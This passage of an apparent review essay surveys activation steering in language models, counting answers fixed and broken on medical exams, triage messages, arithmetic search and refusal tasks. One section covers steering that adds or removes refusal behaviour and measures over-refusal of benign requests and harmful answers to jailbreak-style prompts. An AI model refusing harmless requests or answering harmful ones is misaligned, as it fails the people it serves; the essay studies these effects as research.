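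### Free text and larger models

Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B are small models, now several generations old, and their wrong-way shares come from questions with two permitted answers. Free text has no single token to score, so researchers usually ask another language model to rate the text, which adds a source of error. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that the effect also has to last through a whole response, and that it isn't obvious where in the response to record the activations for the vector.

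Raj compared steering on multiple-choice questions with steering in free responses, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, steering changed the probability of the matching answer by an average of 12 percentage points in the intended direction. Vectors built from the same examples with randomly swapped labels had almost no effect. He then had the models write free responses to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and a language model rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4.

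| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy followed the steering in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced it, although a difference of 0.11 on about 90 pairs of responses could easily be chance. Hallucination increased whichever way Raj steered, which suggests that disturbing the model mattered more than the direction. So a vector that works on multiple-choice questions can move even the average rating the wrong way in free text. The averages don't show how many individual responses moved the wrong way, and Raj didn't check the ratings against human judgments.

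*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors on free text and also found large differences between traits. Vectors that changed the overall structure or style of a response worked most reliably. The vectors came from prompts designed to bring out a style, and their effects dropped significantly on summaries and emails.

There is less evidence on larger models. Tan and colleagues also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the datasets that were easy to steer in smaller models were generally easy to steer in this one. Behaviours that steer unreliably in smaller models are therefore probably unreliable at this size too, but the test compared averages for whole datasets, not the share of inputs that moved the wrong way.

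Backfires also don't always change the answer. If we treat the matching answer as the right one, a break on a two-option question requires a negative Δm, so the share of all inputs that break can't exceed the anti-steerable fraction. That limit ranges from 29% to 43% across the seven types of prompt that Braun and colleagues tested, but the actual share could be as low as zero, depending on the margins.

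## Does steering correct more answers than it spoils?

In the experiments that have counted both, steering usually does not correct more answers than it spoils. A probe can often detect from a model's activations that an answer is wrong, which suggests turning the direction that reveals the mistake into a steering vector and pushing the model the other way. In 2026 several groups tried this on medical exams, patient messages, trivia and arithmetic puzzles. A fixed vector mostly broke at least about as many answers as it fixed, and sometimes changed nothing. A few interventions produced a clear net gain.

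### Medical exam questions

Liu steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,273 multiple-choice medical exam questions, which the model answered after writing out its reasoning. The study focuses on what Liu calls overthinking, meaning wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right. One probe distinguished these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, not much better than the 66.7% that always guessing "other" would have achieved. A second probe distinguished them from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

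Liu built one vector for each of three kinds of failure: overthinking, missing facts and faulty logic. Each vector is the average activation at the end of correct answers minus the average at the end of failed ones. In targeted steering, a program picks the vector that best matches the current activation and adds it at one layer while the model writes. In most tests, the added vector was about 17% as long as the activation it changed. A cruder method adds the direction the three vectors share, whatever the question.

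Liu also tried erasing the overthinking direction, and training a small neural network to calculate a different correction for each activation at layer 16. Liu trained the network to move activations from overthinking failures towards the average for correct answers, with a penalty for changing activations from correct answers.

The counts in the first two rows below come from Liu's percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

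| Intervention | Fixes | Breaks | Fix rate | Break rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted vectors | 142 | 144 | 32% | 17% | −0.2 points |
| Shared direction | 125 | 279 | 28% | 34% | −12.1 points |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | 131 | 177 | 31% | 21% | −3.6 points |
| Nonlinear correction | 140 | 104 | 33% | 12% | +2.8 points |

The fix rate hardly varies between interventions, which differ mainly in how many right answers they broke. Even the shared direction, which did by far the most damage, fixed 28% of the wrong answers. We would expect this if most fixes were due to chance, on questions the model sometimes gets right anyway.

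Liu's five runs of the unmodified model on 397 questions support this suspicion. The model got 208 of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others. On each of these, 40% to 60% of the pairs of runs disagree, so two runs would differ on 21% to 31% of all 397 marks on average. Targeted steering changed 22% of the marks on the exam. The noise on the whole exam was probably lower, because the 397 questions included many that the model was known to find difficult, but it could still account for many of the 142 and 144 changed marks. Liu doesn't report the number of fixes and breaks between two unmodified runs of the exam, which would settle the question.

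Some settings changed more answers than chance can explain. When Liu reran three of them and compared the full text, 38% to 56% of the answers had changed. The nonlinear correction changed 25%, including noise, so steering must have caused some of the extra changes. The answers also shifted towards one option, which made up 33% to 52% of them. With the shared direction and the overthinking vector, there were 2 to 3.6 breaks for every fix. Much of the effect was therefore a bias towards a particular letter, which corrects an answer only when that letter is right.

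Liu tested fixed linear steering in Llama with 29 settings that varied the vector, the layers and the strength. None raised accuracy significantly, and seven lowered it significantly, by between 3.0 and 12.1 points. Liu concludes that the effect is close to zero, which is a fair description of only the other 22 settings, where accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +1.8 points. More strength didn't help either, as the vector from the 81.5% probe changed accuracy by +1.5 points at the usual strength and by −3.8 at double that. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, all nine settings changed accuracy by no more than one point.

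The mistakes were not especially hard to correct. Sampling ten answers to each question and taking the most common one raised accuracy by 7.4 points, but took ten times the compute. Asking the model to criticise its own reasoning fixed 133 answers but broke 208, so breaks are not limited to methods that alter activations.

### Missed hazards in patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested four methods on medical triage, where a model decides whether a message describes a hazard that needs action. They used 144 hazard cases and 256 benign ones. A fix here is a hazard that the model missed before the intervention and detects after it, and a break is the reverse.

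The first method used Steerling-8B, a model that routes part of its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. An experimenter can set the activation of any concept by hand. Basu and colleagues chose 20 concepts related to the type of hazard in each case and tried several activation values from 0 to 1.

The other methods used Qwen 2.5 7B. One relied on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of many features. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features that differed between hazards and benign cases, and set the top 20 to their average level on detected hazards. The last two methods took the average activation for detected hazards, subtracted the average for missed ones, and added the resulting direction to the activation at the last token. Basu and colleagues call this activation patching at layer 22 and a truthfulness separator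 vector at layer 23.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Detections broken | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Truthfulness direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
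| Truthfulness direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The concept results cover only the hazards in the 200 cases that a doctor wrote for the study. Steering broke more than half of the detections, but Steerling could barely tell hazards from benign cases to begin with. It flagged 35% of all hazards and 30% of all benign cases. Basu and colleagues also sampled its original answers at temperature 1.0, which adds a lot of randomness. If the model flagged 36% of the doctor-written hazards at random on every run, a rerun without any intervention would fix 36% of the misses and break 64% of the detections. Setting random concepts to zero fixed 31% and broke 62%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the hazard concepts gave no useful control, but it does little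 to show that steering destroys sound judgments.

Steering along the truthfulness direction at strength 10 gave the best result in the study. It fixed 24% of the missed hazards (19) and broke 6% of the detections (4), a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. At strength 5, the truthfulness direction produced 10 more fixes than breaks, while a random direction produced 6 more breaks than fixes. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

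The +15 also calls for caution because it is the best result from five strengths, and Basu and colleagues tested the direction on the same 144 hazards they had used to calculate it. They also identified detections by searching the model's text for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed answers that recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised Qwen's original detections from 65 to 105, so at least 40 of the 79 supposed misses were differences in wording. Basu and colleagues argue that this flaw affects steered and unsteered answers equally. It does apply to both, but steering that only changed an answer's wording could still be counted as a fix.

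### What happened to the benign cases?

The counts above leave out all 256 benign cases. Qwen handled 216 of them correctly and raised a false alarm on the other 40. Steering along a direction that points from missed hazards towards detected ones might make the model better at recognising hazards, or it might make the model recommend urgent care more often whatever the message. Either effect would fix missed hazards and break few detections, so only the benign cases can be used to tell them apart.

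Basu and colleagues don't report the false alarms after steering. In overall accuracy, 15 new false alarms would cancel out the net gain of 15 hazards. That is 7% of the 216 benign cases that the model had handled correctly. A missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary call to a doctor, so a hospital might accept more false alarms than that. But hazards were 36% of the test cases and only 6% of the real patient messages in the study. At the same rates, steering would catch about 6 more hazards per 1,000 real messages, while each percentage point added to the false alarm rate would produce about 9 more false alarms.

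### No changes, or many that cancel?

Liu's targeted vectors and Basu's autoencoder features both had a net effect of about zero, but the vectors switched 286 answers between right and wrong, while the features switched none. For a user, the vectors put right answers at risk, while the features are harmless but useless.

When many marks change but the fixes and breaks cancel, something clearly altered the answers, and the researcher has to find out how much of the change was due to chance. When no marks change, the intervention may have been too weak to overcome the margins, later layers may have compensated for it, or the code may never have applied it. Measuring logit differences can help, because even a weak intervention will shift them if the code applied it. Another check is a positive control like Liu's refusal test, which used the same code for an intervention known to work.

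Basu and colleagues attribute their null result to compensation by later layers, but they report no positive control for the autoencoder. Passing an activation through an autoencoder normally loses some information, so it should change at least a few answers. None changed, even with random features and at double strength, so a fault in the setup is a serious possibility.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) handles this more strictly. The experimenters planned to steer a model along a probe's direction, and decided in advance to check that steering towards a different answer, at the point where the model states its answer, changed some answers. It changed none of 400, so they classed the experiment as uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the direction mattered.

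Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report the broadest null result in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 trivia questions. For each model, they calculated a direction separating correct from made-up answers and added it once, at one layer, just before the model began to answer. They tried six strengths, three positive and three negative. Steering corrected 0% of the wrong answers in all 42 combinations of model and strength.

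Roy and colleagues scored only the answers that were originally wrong, so the study has no break count. It also has no positive control and doesn't count wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers, so the steering might have altered hundreds of answers without correcting any, or it might have altered none. The fix rate stayed at 0% when they sampled answers at temperature 0.7 instead of using greedy decoding, which is surprising because resampling would normally correct a few mistakes by luck. Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany made-up answers without causing them, or that their steering method may be badly calibrated, and say they can't tell which.

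### Steering a search

Researchers can intervene at many points in a long answer. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game called ChainSearch, in which the model has to combine some of six given numbers to reach a target. The model writes down each step and can go back to an earlier state when it gets stuck. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it might try 6 × 75 = 450, go back, and then find 10 × 50 − 75.

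Because a program can work out whether the target is still within reach after each step, Nwadike and colleagues could mark every step as well as the final answer. They trained a model with just 3 million parameters, small enough to search thoroughly for useful directions. It solved 71% of new problems. Probes could predict whether the final answer would be right better than chance from early in the search, and by the end their AUROC was about 0.94. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right case scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.)

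Nwadike and colleagues built directions from probes and from average differences, and trained vectors directly to make a correct final answer more likely. They chose the settings on separate validation problems, then ran each test problem with and without steering. Three of their results for steering attention heads follow, each on 256 problems.

| Direction | Fixes | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 5 | 4 |
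| Directly trained vector | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, applied to all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

No attention-head setting in this comparison fixed more than five answers. At most ten answers changed between right and wrong in any of the three tests, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Reversing a direction's sign made no consistent difference, and heads chosen for how well they separated right answers from wrong ones did no better than heads chosen at random.

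In a further test on 512 problems, Nwadike and colleagues steered the model once before the first arithmetic step, before every step, or both before every step and after each new or restored state. Steering more often changed more answers, but mainly by adding breaks. A weak intervention can therefore look safe because it changes few answers, and strengthening it may change the ratio of fixes to breaks.

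### Why is detecting a mistake easier than correcting it?

A probe can detect mistakes from any pattern that tends to accompany them, but a steering vector has to change whatever produces them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found, in four models, that one direction perfectly distinguished prompts about invented people or things from prompts about real ones but barely affected whether the model made up an answer. Another direction did make the model refuse, but it was only a weak detector. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, at angles of about 78° to 83°. Turning the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test.

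*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studied models working from a corrupted earlier value. Removing that value reduced the share of cases in which a probe signalled an error from nearly 100% to between 32% and 39%. Accuracy did not improve to match, so losing the error signal evidently does not mean the answer has been corrected.

A high probe score can also exaggerate what the model knows. Basu and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.98 for hazards, while Qwen detected 45% of them, and they describe the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action. But AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazards above benign cases, so it can't be compared directly with a detection rate. The probe may also have recognised the type of text. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished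 these two sources would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, which suggests that wording alone was very informative.

Even a genuine error signal may not identify the right answer. Triage has two options, so knowing that the model is wrong is enough to correct it. On a question with more options, knowing this only rules out the model's answer. A single vector for "towards correct" would have to raise option B on one question and option D on the next.

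Liu's main explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs for its ordinary work. About 88% of each failure vector's squared length lay along the direction that all three shared, so steering along a failure vector also disturbs the reasoning behind correct answers. The refusal direction, which Liu could steer, barely overlapped with this shared direction. The damage from adding the shared direction fits this account. Agarwal and colleagues found that subtracting a direction was similarly unselective, removing correct minus signs as well as mistaken ones.

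The overlap can't be the whole explanation, though. An 88% share means that each vector was only about 20° from the shared direction, yet the score fell 0.2 points with targeted steering and 12.1 with the shared direction. How the program selected and applied the vectors may also have mattered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the overthinking direction overlapped almost as much, but steering with the shared direction did no harm.

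Alternatively, the model may need the overthinking direction itself to reason correctly. Erasing it would then break right answers by removing something essential rather than by disturbing something close to it. Liu points out that the results fit both accounts equally well. Under either account, erasing this direction should do more damage than erasing a random one, which is what happened.

Mistakes may also build up while the model writes. A probe on the activation at the end of the question predicted overthinking with only 54.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The signal became clearer only as the model wrote its answer. A vector based on finished answers may therefore be unsuitable for the early steps, where the mistake begins. Liu found that steering only the first half of each answer lowered accuracy by 11 points, while steering only the second half or the whole answer lowered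 it by 7.

If steering failed on ChainSearch only because later mistakes undid an early correction, it should at least have improved the next step. Nwadike and colleagues found no consistent improvement there either. Accumulated errors might still explain why their directly trained vectors failed. Those vectors were trained only to make the right final answer more likely after a fixed written search, but in the test the model wrote a new search, which could go wrong in new ways.

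*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in experiments on Gemma-3-4B, a vector meant to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer already had more probability, even when that answer was wrong. Such a vector would mostly reinforce the model's existing answers, which could explain a zero effect with few changed answers. It doesn't easily explain why more than a third of the answers changed in some of Liu's settings.

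### When does steering produce a net gain?

Liu's nonlinear correction outperformed the fixed vectors by breaking fewer answers. Its fix rate was about the same, but its break rate was 12%, compared with 17% for the targeted vectors. The correction is a network that could respond differently to different activations, and its training penalised changes to activations from correct answers. The gain of 2.8 points is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.025), but it is a single positive result after many attempts, and no matching test was run with a network trained on random labels. The result is encouraging evidence that corrections should depend on the input, but it needs repeating.

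*Legible Failures* (2026) reports larger gains with a method that chooses a direction for each input. Eight models had to recall one of six pairings from a prompt after 256 tokens of distracting text. A probe read from the activations which of the six possible answers the model had stored. When this differed from the model's answer, the experimenters steered in the direction from the average activation for the model's answer to the average for the probe's.

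Accuracy rose by 16.8 points on average, with a 95% interval of 6.6 to 28.0. The probe in this experiment identifies a specific answer, so the vector has a definite target, whereas Liu's vectors could only push towards correctness in general. The task is also much simpler than a medical exam, because the model only has to retrieve the right answer from the prompt. Even so, the method broke between 3% and 36% of the originally right answers, depending on the model. These breaks occurred where the probe misread an answer the model had got right.

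*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a follow-up study, traced how this benefit develops in two sizes of the Pythia model. Early in training, steering towards the probe's answer hardly helped, but steering towards the true answer, supplied by the experimenters, already corrected many of the same models' mistakes. The early models could therefore respond to steering, and the initial failure may be partly due to poor targets. The saved results aren't enough to separate the effect of poor targets from changes in how strongly the models responded.

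A probe can also be useful without steering. Liu used one to decide which exam answers to withhold. Accuracy on the 60% of answers that the probe rated most reliable was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on the full set. Withholding can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it does lose some right answers, and someone else has to deal with the unanswered questions.

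## Where do breaks occur, and can selective steering avoid them?

Breaks often occur on inputs that resemble the ones an intervention targets. For example, steering a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it refuse harmless questions on the same subjects, while its answers to unrelated exam questions hardly change. Selective methods steer only some inputs, or steer some more strongly than others. They avoid many breaks but work less well on these similar inputs, which are the hardest to tell apart from the targets.

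### What can a general test miss?

Researchers usually check for side effects with fluency measures and general exams. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that these checks cover only one of three things an intervention should preserve. They study steering that makes an overcautious model more willing to answer harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. General specificity means the model remains fluent and knowledgeable. Control specificity means it keeps closely related behaviour, in this case refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means it also keeps that behaviour when the inputs change. In their experiments, steering largely preserved the first two but not the third.

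A general test can miss damage to related behaviour because few of its inputs test that behaviour. Suppose 1% of the questions on a test resemble harmful requests, and an intervention breaks 30% of the model's right answers to those questions and no others. Accuracy falls by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Multiple-choice tests can also miss new refusals, because researchers often mark them by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, which gives the model no way to refuse.

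### Testing the neighbours of a repaired answer

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on prompts close to the original mistake. They call the repairs "patches", but all four methods are forms of steering. They gave 15,314 harmful prompts to eight models. For each model, they kept 50 prompts after checking by hand that the model had given a usable harmful answer, so each prompt had a confirmed mistake for a repair to fix.

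A language model then wrote 29 neighbours for each prompt. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with different punctuation, capital letters or spelling. The other ten are benign. Five keep the form of the harmful request, and five reuse its key words in a question. If the harmful request were "Give me five ways to forge a train ticket", a neighbour with the same form might be "Give me five ways to decorate a birthday card". One with the same words might be "What is the penalty for using a forged train ticket?"

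Canesse and colleagues define two scores, which they average over the 50 prompts:

harmful-neighbour correction = refusals / 20 (the original prompt and its 19 variants),

benign-neighbour preservation = responses that are not refusals / 10.

One of the four methods, conditional steering, adds a refusal vector only when the model's activations resemble those from harmful prompts. On Llama 8B, it lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only 0.07 points, but it lowered benign preservation by 26.3 points. On Gemma 4B, the drops were 0.52 and 22.0 points. Someone who looked only at MMLU would conclude that the repair did almost no harm.

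Both scores are averages after steering, so they don't measure paired breaks directly. But Canesse and colleagues also scored the unsteered models, which puts bounds on the breaks. Llama 8B answered 97.1% of the benign neighbours without steering and 70.8% with conditional steering. Breaks therefore make up between 26.3% and 29.2% of the benign neighbours, or 27% to 30% of those the model had answered. The range is narrow because the unsteered model refused very few benign prompts, so steering had few refusals to fix.

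The bounds for the harmful prompts are much wider. Refusals rose from 31.2% to 81.5%, so fixes could be from 50.3% to 68.8% of these prompts, and breaks from 0 to 18.5%. A break here is a harmful request that the model refused before steering but answered afterwards.

The scores also record only whether the model refused, so a harmless question that gets a garbled answer counts as preserved. An automatic classifier identified the refusals. When three people checked 202 responses, the classifier had missed 11 of the 78 that at least two of them considered refusals, and had wrongly flagged 4 others. The true preservation scores are therefore probably a little lower than the published ones.

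### How do selective methods decide?

Conditional steering works like a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, extract a condition vector c from the activations on two sets of prompts, one that should trigger steering and one that shouldn't. For a new prompt, the method measures how closely the activation h at a chosen layer lines up with c. In its basic form, this is

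|h · c| / (|h| |c|),

the cosine similarity without its sign. If the result is on the right side of a threshold, the method adds the refusal vector while the model writes its response. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

*AdaSteer* (2025) varies the strength for each prompt instead. It uses one vector that pushes towards refusal and another that pushes towards answering, and calculates a strength for each from the prompt's position along a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction. Canesse and colleagues tested a version in which they set the second vector's strength using harmless prompts that the refusal vector alone had made the model refuse, so the second vector is meant to undo breaks.

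Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, criticise hand-set thresholds and use no switch. They replace the fixed vector with Δh, where h is the activation and Δ is a matrix, so the change depends on the activation. They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. To do this, they find directions in which a sample of benign activations has almost no component, and make Δ respond only to those directions.

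For example, suppose every benign activation in the sample has the form (x, y, 0), while harmful ones have 2 as their third number. If we multiply the third number by r/2, where r is the refusal vector, and add the result to the activation, the benign activations don't change and the harmful ones gain r. But this works only for benign prompts like those in the sample. The activation for a benign prompt that resembles a harmful request might have 1 as its third number, and would gain half of r.

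A method can also set the strength for each token. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe at each layer to calculate a number g between 0 and 1, which is higher when the activation resembles those from unwanted text. The new activation is

(1 − g)h + gT(h),

where T(h) is the fully steered activation. If g is 0.1, the token gets a tenth of the change. On Qwen 2.5 7B, adding this to ordinary mean-difference steering lowered a toxicity score from 14.2% to 9.8% at almost the same MMLU accuracy. However, the main results judge preservation by MMLU and by how well the model predicts Wikipedia text, so they can't show what happened to close neighbours. *GAPS* (2026) goes further and decides separately for each number in the activation whether to change it.

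### Selective against always-on steering

Canesse and colleagues compared conditional steering, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer with a method that adds the refusal vector on every prompt. The table gives their results for two models.

| Model | Method | Harmful neighbours refused | Benign neighbours answered | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B** | No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| | Always-on | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
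| | Conditional | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
| | AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| | AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| **Gemma 4B** | No steering | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| | Always-on | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.20 |
| | Conditional | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.52 |
| | AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.00 |
| | AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.20 |

Selective steering clearly helps on these models. On Gemma 4B, AdaSteer refused as many harmful prompts as always-on steering, and its answer rate on benign prompts was 58 points higher. But on Llama 8B, every selective method still lowered benign preservation by 23 to 32 points.

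MMLU was a poor guide to this damage. On Gemma 4B, the three selective methods rank in the opposite order on MMLU and on benign preservation. Conditional steering lost the least on MMLU and the most on benign neighbours, while AlphaSteer lost 10.2 points on MMLU and only 4.0 on benign neighbours. So a local test, such as the one on benign neighbours, can also miss general damage.

Conditional and always-on steering used the same refusal vector at the same strength, so dividing the conditional losses by the always-on losses gives a rough estimate of how often the switch turned on. For Gemma 4B, this is 0.52/17.20, or 3%, of the MMLU questions, and 22.0/70.4, or 31%, of the benign neighbours. For Llama 8B, the figures are 1% and 53%. The estimate assumes that steering does the same average damage wherever it acts, and conditional steering may also have acted on fewer layers. Still, it suggests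 that the MMLU losses were tiny because the switch hardly ever turned on, so the test couldn't measure what the steering does when it acts.

The ranking of the methods also changed on a larger model, Llama-4-Scout (109 billion parameters), where always-on steering preserved 94.5% of the benign answers and AlphaSteer only 74.8%. But the model refused 79.7% of the harmful prompts with AlphaSteer, compared with 62.5% with always-on steering. Each method used only one steering strength per model, so some of the differences may reflect that strength rather than how well the method selected which prompts to steer. Testing several strengths and comparing the methods at equal refusal rates on harmful prompts would separate the two effects.

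The choice of neighbours affected conditional steering most. When Canesse and colleagues had a different language model write the neighbours, conditional steering's loss of benign preservation on Llama 8B grew from 26.3 to 37.6 points. Averaged over the four smaller models, the other methods' preservation scores changed by two points or less.

Canesse and colleagues also distinguished between words and sentence form as triggers for refusing innocent requests. On Llama 8B, AlphaSteer rarely refused innocent questions that reused harmful words, but often refused innocent requests with the same form as a harmful one. Conditional steering caused more refusals based on form in Llama 8B and more based on words in Gemma 4B, while always-on steering caused many of both. Refusals triggered by words would affect people such as a journalist who writes about forgery, while those triggered by form could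 affect anyone who asks for "five ways" to do something.

### How do false alarms become breaks?

As with Li and Li's router, the number of breaks is the number of right answers, times the false-alarm rate (the share of right answers on which the method acts), times the break rate among those answers. The number of fixes is the number of wrong answers, times the share that the method detects, times the fix rate among those answers.

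Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, give enough counts to estimate these rates. They trained a detector to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B's final answer would be wrong, using its activations in the last steps of its reasoning. On 1,319 school maths problems, the detector flagged 12.3% of the solutions, or about 162, of which 90 were wrong. In each flagged solution, they inserted "Step" just before the answer to make the model continue reasoning. This changes the text rather than the activations, but the same calculation applies.

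Among the exposed cases, the insertion fixed 26 of the 90 wrong solutions (29%) and broke 14 of the roughly 72 right ones (19%), for a net gain of 0.9 points over the whole test. Without the detector, the same insertion lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The gain could be luck, since McNemar's test on these fixes and breaks gives a p-value of 0.08.

The break-even formula given earlier also applies to the flagged answers alone. If q is the share of them that are wrong, and f and b are the exposed fix and break rates, a net gain requires

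q > b/(f + b).

With these rates, at least 40% of the flagged answers need to be wrong, and in this experiment about 56% were. But q depends on the model's accuracy as well as the detector. Suppose a detector flags 60% of wrong answers and 6% of right ones. The next table shows the results for 1,000 questions with the same exposed fix and break rates.

| Baseline accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | q | Fixes | Breaks |
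|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90 | 51 | 64% | 26 | 10 |
| 97% | 18 | 58 | 24% | 5 | 11 |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but on the more accurate model, most of the answers it selects for steering are already right, and the net gain becomes a net loss.

Detectors can also perform worse on a new task or with different instructions. Sun and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.87 on the maths problems, but 0.73 on a harder maths test and 0.64 on MMLU. Its AUROC fell to 0.60 on the original type of problem when the instructions no longer specified an answer format. A threshold that produces few false alarms in one setting may therefore produce many in another.

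A good detector can reduce the harm from a bad intervention, but it can't make the intervention helpful. When Sun and colleagues inserted "Wait, let me double check" in every solution, accuracy fell by 30.5 points. When they inserted it only in solutions the detector flagged, accuracy still fell by 0.7 points.

They had more success with a method that steers activations back towards the average path of correct solutions when they move too far from it. On six-step problems, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0%, and at least 97% of the right solutions stayed right. Breaks were at most 2.3% of these problems, which puts the fix rate between 31% and 40%. Seven-step problems improved by a similar amount, while those with five steps or fewer hardly changed. The low break rate is encouraging, but it is measured over all right solutions in the group, so it doesn't show how many of them the method steered.

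### Side effects on unrelated outputs

Steering can also damage behaviours unrelated to its target. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. This mainly suppressed stereotyped outputs in models that had only been pretrained, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The difference did not show in aggregate scores. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more.

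In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affected others, using 67 behaviours in three models. Side effects were common and often one-way, so steering one behaviour could change a second even if steering the second didn't change the first. Their size depended mostly on the steered behaviour. The team could forecast the direction of side effects from the unsteered model's activations much better than simple baselines could, which would help researchers decide what to test before they use a steering vector.

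Prompting can also change a model's behaviour without retraining, so it is a useful comparison for steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models. No activation steering method, including one that adjusts its strength for each token, produced stronger expression of the target concept than a well-written prompt without causing larger side effects overall. However, the model was supposed to express the concept in every response, so the comparison doesn't test how well a method avoids changing responses that should stay the same.

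Steering can also change how a model writes. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, steered three models on 11 behaviours and had another language model rate 15 properties of the text, such as formality, ambiguity and use of evidence. The shift in ratings was statistically significant in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and property. Steered text was usually more ambiguous and contradictory. Because the samples were large, even small shifts could be significant, but the most consistent changes were also substantial. Perplexity, a common fluency measure based on how predictable the text is, had a correlation of at most 0.38 with any of the properties, so it would miss many of these changes.

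Adarsh and colleagues then added a second vector to reverse the change in one property at a time. It restored the original rating in 78% of cases, and in about 93% of those the model still preferred the answer that the first vector favoured. Some successes may be due to chance, because they had selected cases where the rating moved from one end of the scale to the other and then increased the second vector's strength until the rating returned. In normal use, a further detector would have to find the outputs that need correcting. The second vector may also cause damage. Adarsh and colleagues read 484 of the restored texts and found defects in 26%, most often repetition.

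## Why can removing a component change nothing, or even help?

Removing a component that helps a model give the right answer often makes no answers wrong. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts an early test in which researchers removed each of the 144 attention heads of the language model BERT in turn and found that most made little difference. The remaining components may be enough to produce the right answer, or their output may change to make up for the loss. Removing a component can also fix answers, because some components push against the answer the model currently favours.

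### Three components and a threshold

Suppose three components each add 2 to the score for "Rome", and the model answers "Rome" if the total is above some threshold. The total is 6 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, where the components add nothing. Ablating one component in the clean run leaves 4. Patching one component's clean output into the corrupted run gives 2.

| Total must be above | Ablate one component (6 → 4) | Patch one component in (0 → 2) |
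|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept right | Fix |
| 3 | Kept right | Still wrong |
| 5 | Break | Still wrong |

When the threshold is 1, each component is sufficient for the answer and none is necessary. When it is 5, each is necessary and none is sufficient. When it is 3, no single component is necessary or sufficient, but any two are sufficient, and removing any two breaks the answer. With a threshold of 3, an experimenter who tested the components one at a time would see no fixes or breaks, and might conclude that none of them matters.

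The components do the same thing in all three rows, so the counts depend on how far the total support exceeds what the answer needs. More generally, if n components each add c and the total must exceed t, removing one breaks the answer when (n − 1)c ≤ t, and patching one in fixes it when c > t. These conditions can't both hold when there are two or more components. Measuring the score itself would show a change of 2 in every row.

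### Why do patching and ablation disagree?

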